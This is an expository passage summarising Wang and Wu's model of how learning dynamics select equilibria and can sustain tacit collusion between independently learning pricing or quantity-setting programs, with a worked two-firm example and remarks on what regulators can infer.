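Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, ask which of the many equilibria will last. They extend the model of Yang and Wu, in which players test their beliefs about each other and experiment more often when they expect low payoffs. In the extension, players hold a separate belief for each state and may see only noisy signals of the others' actions. In both models, a player whose belief passes the test at the end of a block still draws a new one with a small probability ξ^f(V), where f is increasing. Wang and Wu change V to the player's expected discounted payoff.

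As ξ goes to 0, the learners again spend almost all their blocks near equilibria in which the lowest f(V) among the players is as high as possible. In the single-round version of the running game, this rule led to mutual defection because that was the only equilibrium. With recall 1 and δ above 1/2, cooperative equilibria exist too. No feasible outcome gives the worse-off player more than 3, so if Wang and Wu's assumptions hold and the learning parameters are suitable, the learners each end up with close to 3.

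They also prove that longer recall never lowers the selected minimum. Players with recall L + 1 can ignore the oldest round, so every equilibrium with recall L is still available to them and the best available minimum cannot fall.

Their main application is competition between firms that choose quantities. They measure collusion with an index that is 0 if the worst-off firm earns only the lowest profit that any firm makes in the one-round equilibrium, and 1 if it earns an equal share of the highest possible joint profit. If firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe each other accurately enough, some choice of learning parameters gives every stochastically stable state a positive index. If the firms are identical and some equal division of output maximises joint profit, the index can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

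In the earlier example of two firms with unit costs of 1/2, each firm earns 1/36 in the one-round equilibrium and 1/32 if they split the collusive profit. A firm that breaks the arrangement can gain at most 1/256 in that round, and each later round of ordinary competition costs it 1/288. Two rounds of punishment are therefore enough to deter it if δ is above about 0.67 and the firms observe each other's output exactly. The strategy in Wang and Wu's proof then needs only two rounds of memory.

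Wang and Wu describe collusion as inevitable under these conditions, but the conditions include learning parameters that someone has to choose. The firms must also know a good deal about the market, keep to common blocks, and restart the game repeatedly to gather data about its opening rounds. The number of histories grows quickly with recall. If each of the two firms can choose among 25 output levels, recall 2 gives more than 390,000 histories, and each firm needs a belief about its rival for each one. Wang and Wu leave decentralised and scalable versions of the method to future work.

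### The objection that almost anything can happen

If learners can sustain almost any individually rational payoff, the theory seems to predict very little. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues see a benefit in this variety, because players stuck in a poor equilibrium know that a better, stable one exists and might discover and adopt it. In the running game, however, both players always defecting is also a strict equilibrium. A learner who tries cooperating alone does worse, so the existence of a better equilibrium does not give either player a way to reach it.

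The theorems imply that no pair of learners can permanently settle on an equilibrium that gives one of them less than 1 in the running game. They don't cover tit-for-tat because it is not a strict equilibrium. The more useful lesson for a regulator is that prices need not be competitive just because the programs learn independently and never communicate, since high prices are also stable under standard learning rules.

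Predicting long-run payoffs more precisely requires more than the payoff table and the name of the algorithm. In Bertrand and colleagues' model, the players' starting estimates determine whether they average 1, 2 or 3. In Wang and Wu's model, the long-run outcome depends on how the players experiment, not on where they start. Testing either prediction on real pricing software would require details that firms rarely publish, such as the program's initial values and its rule for trying new prices.
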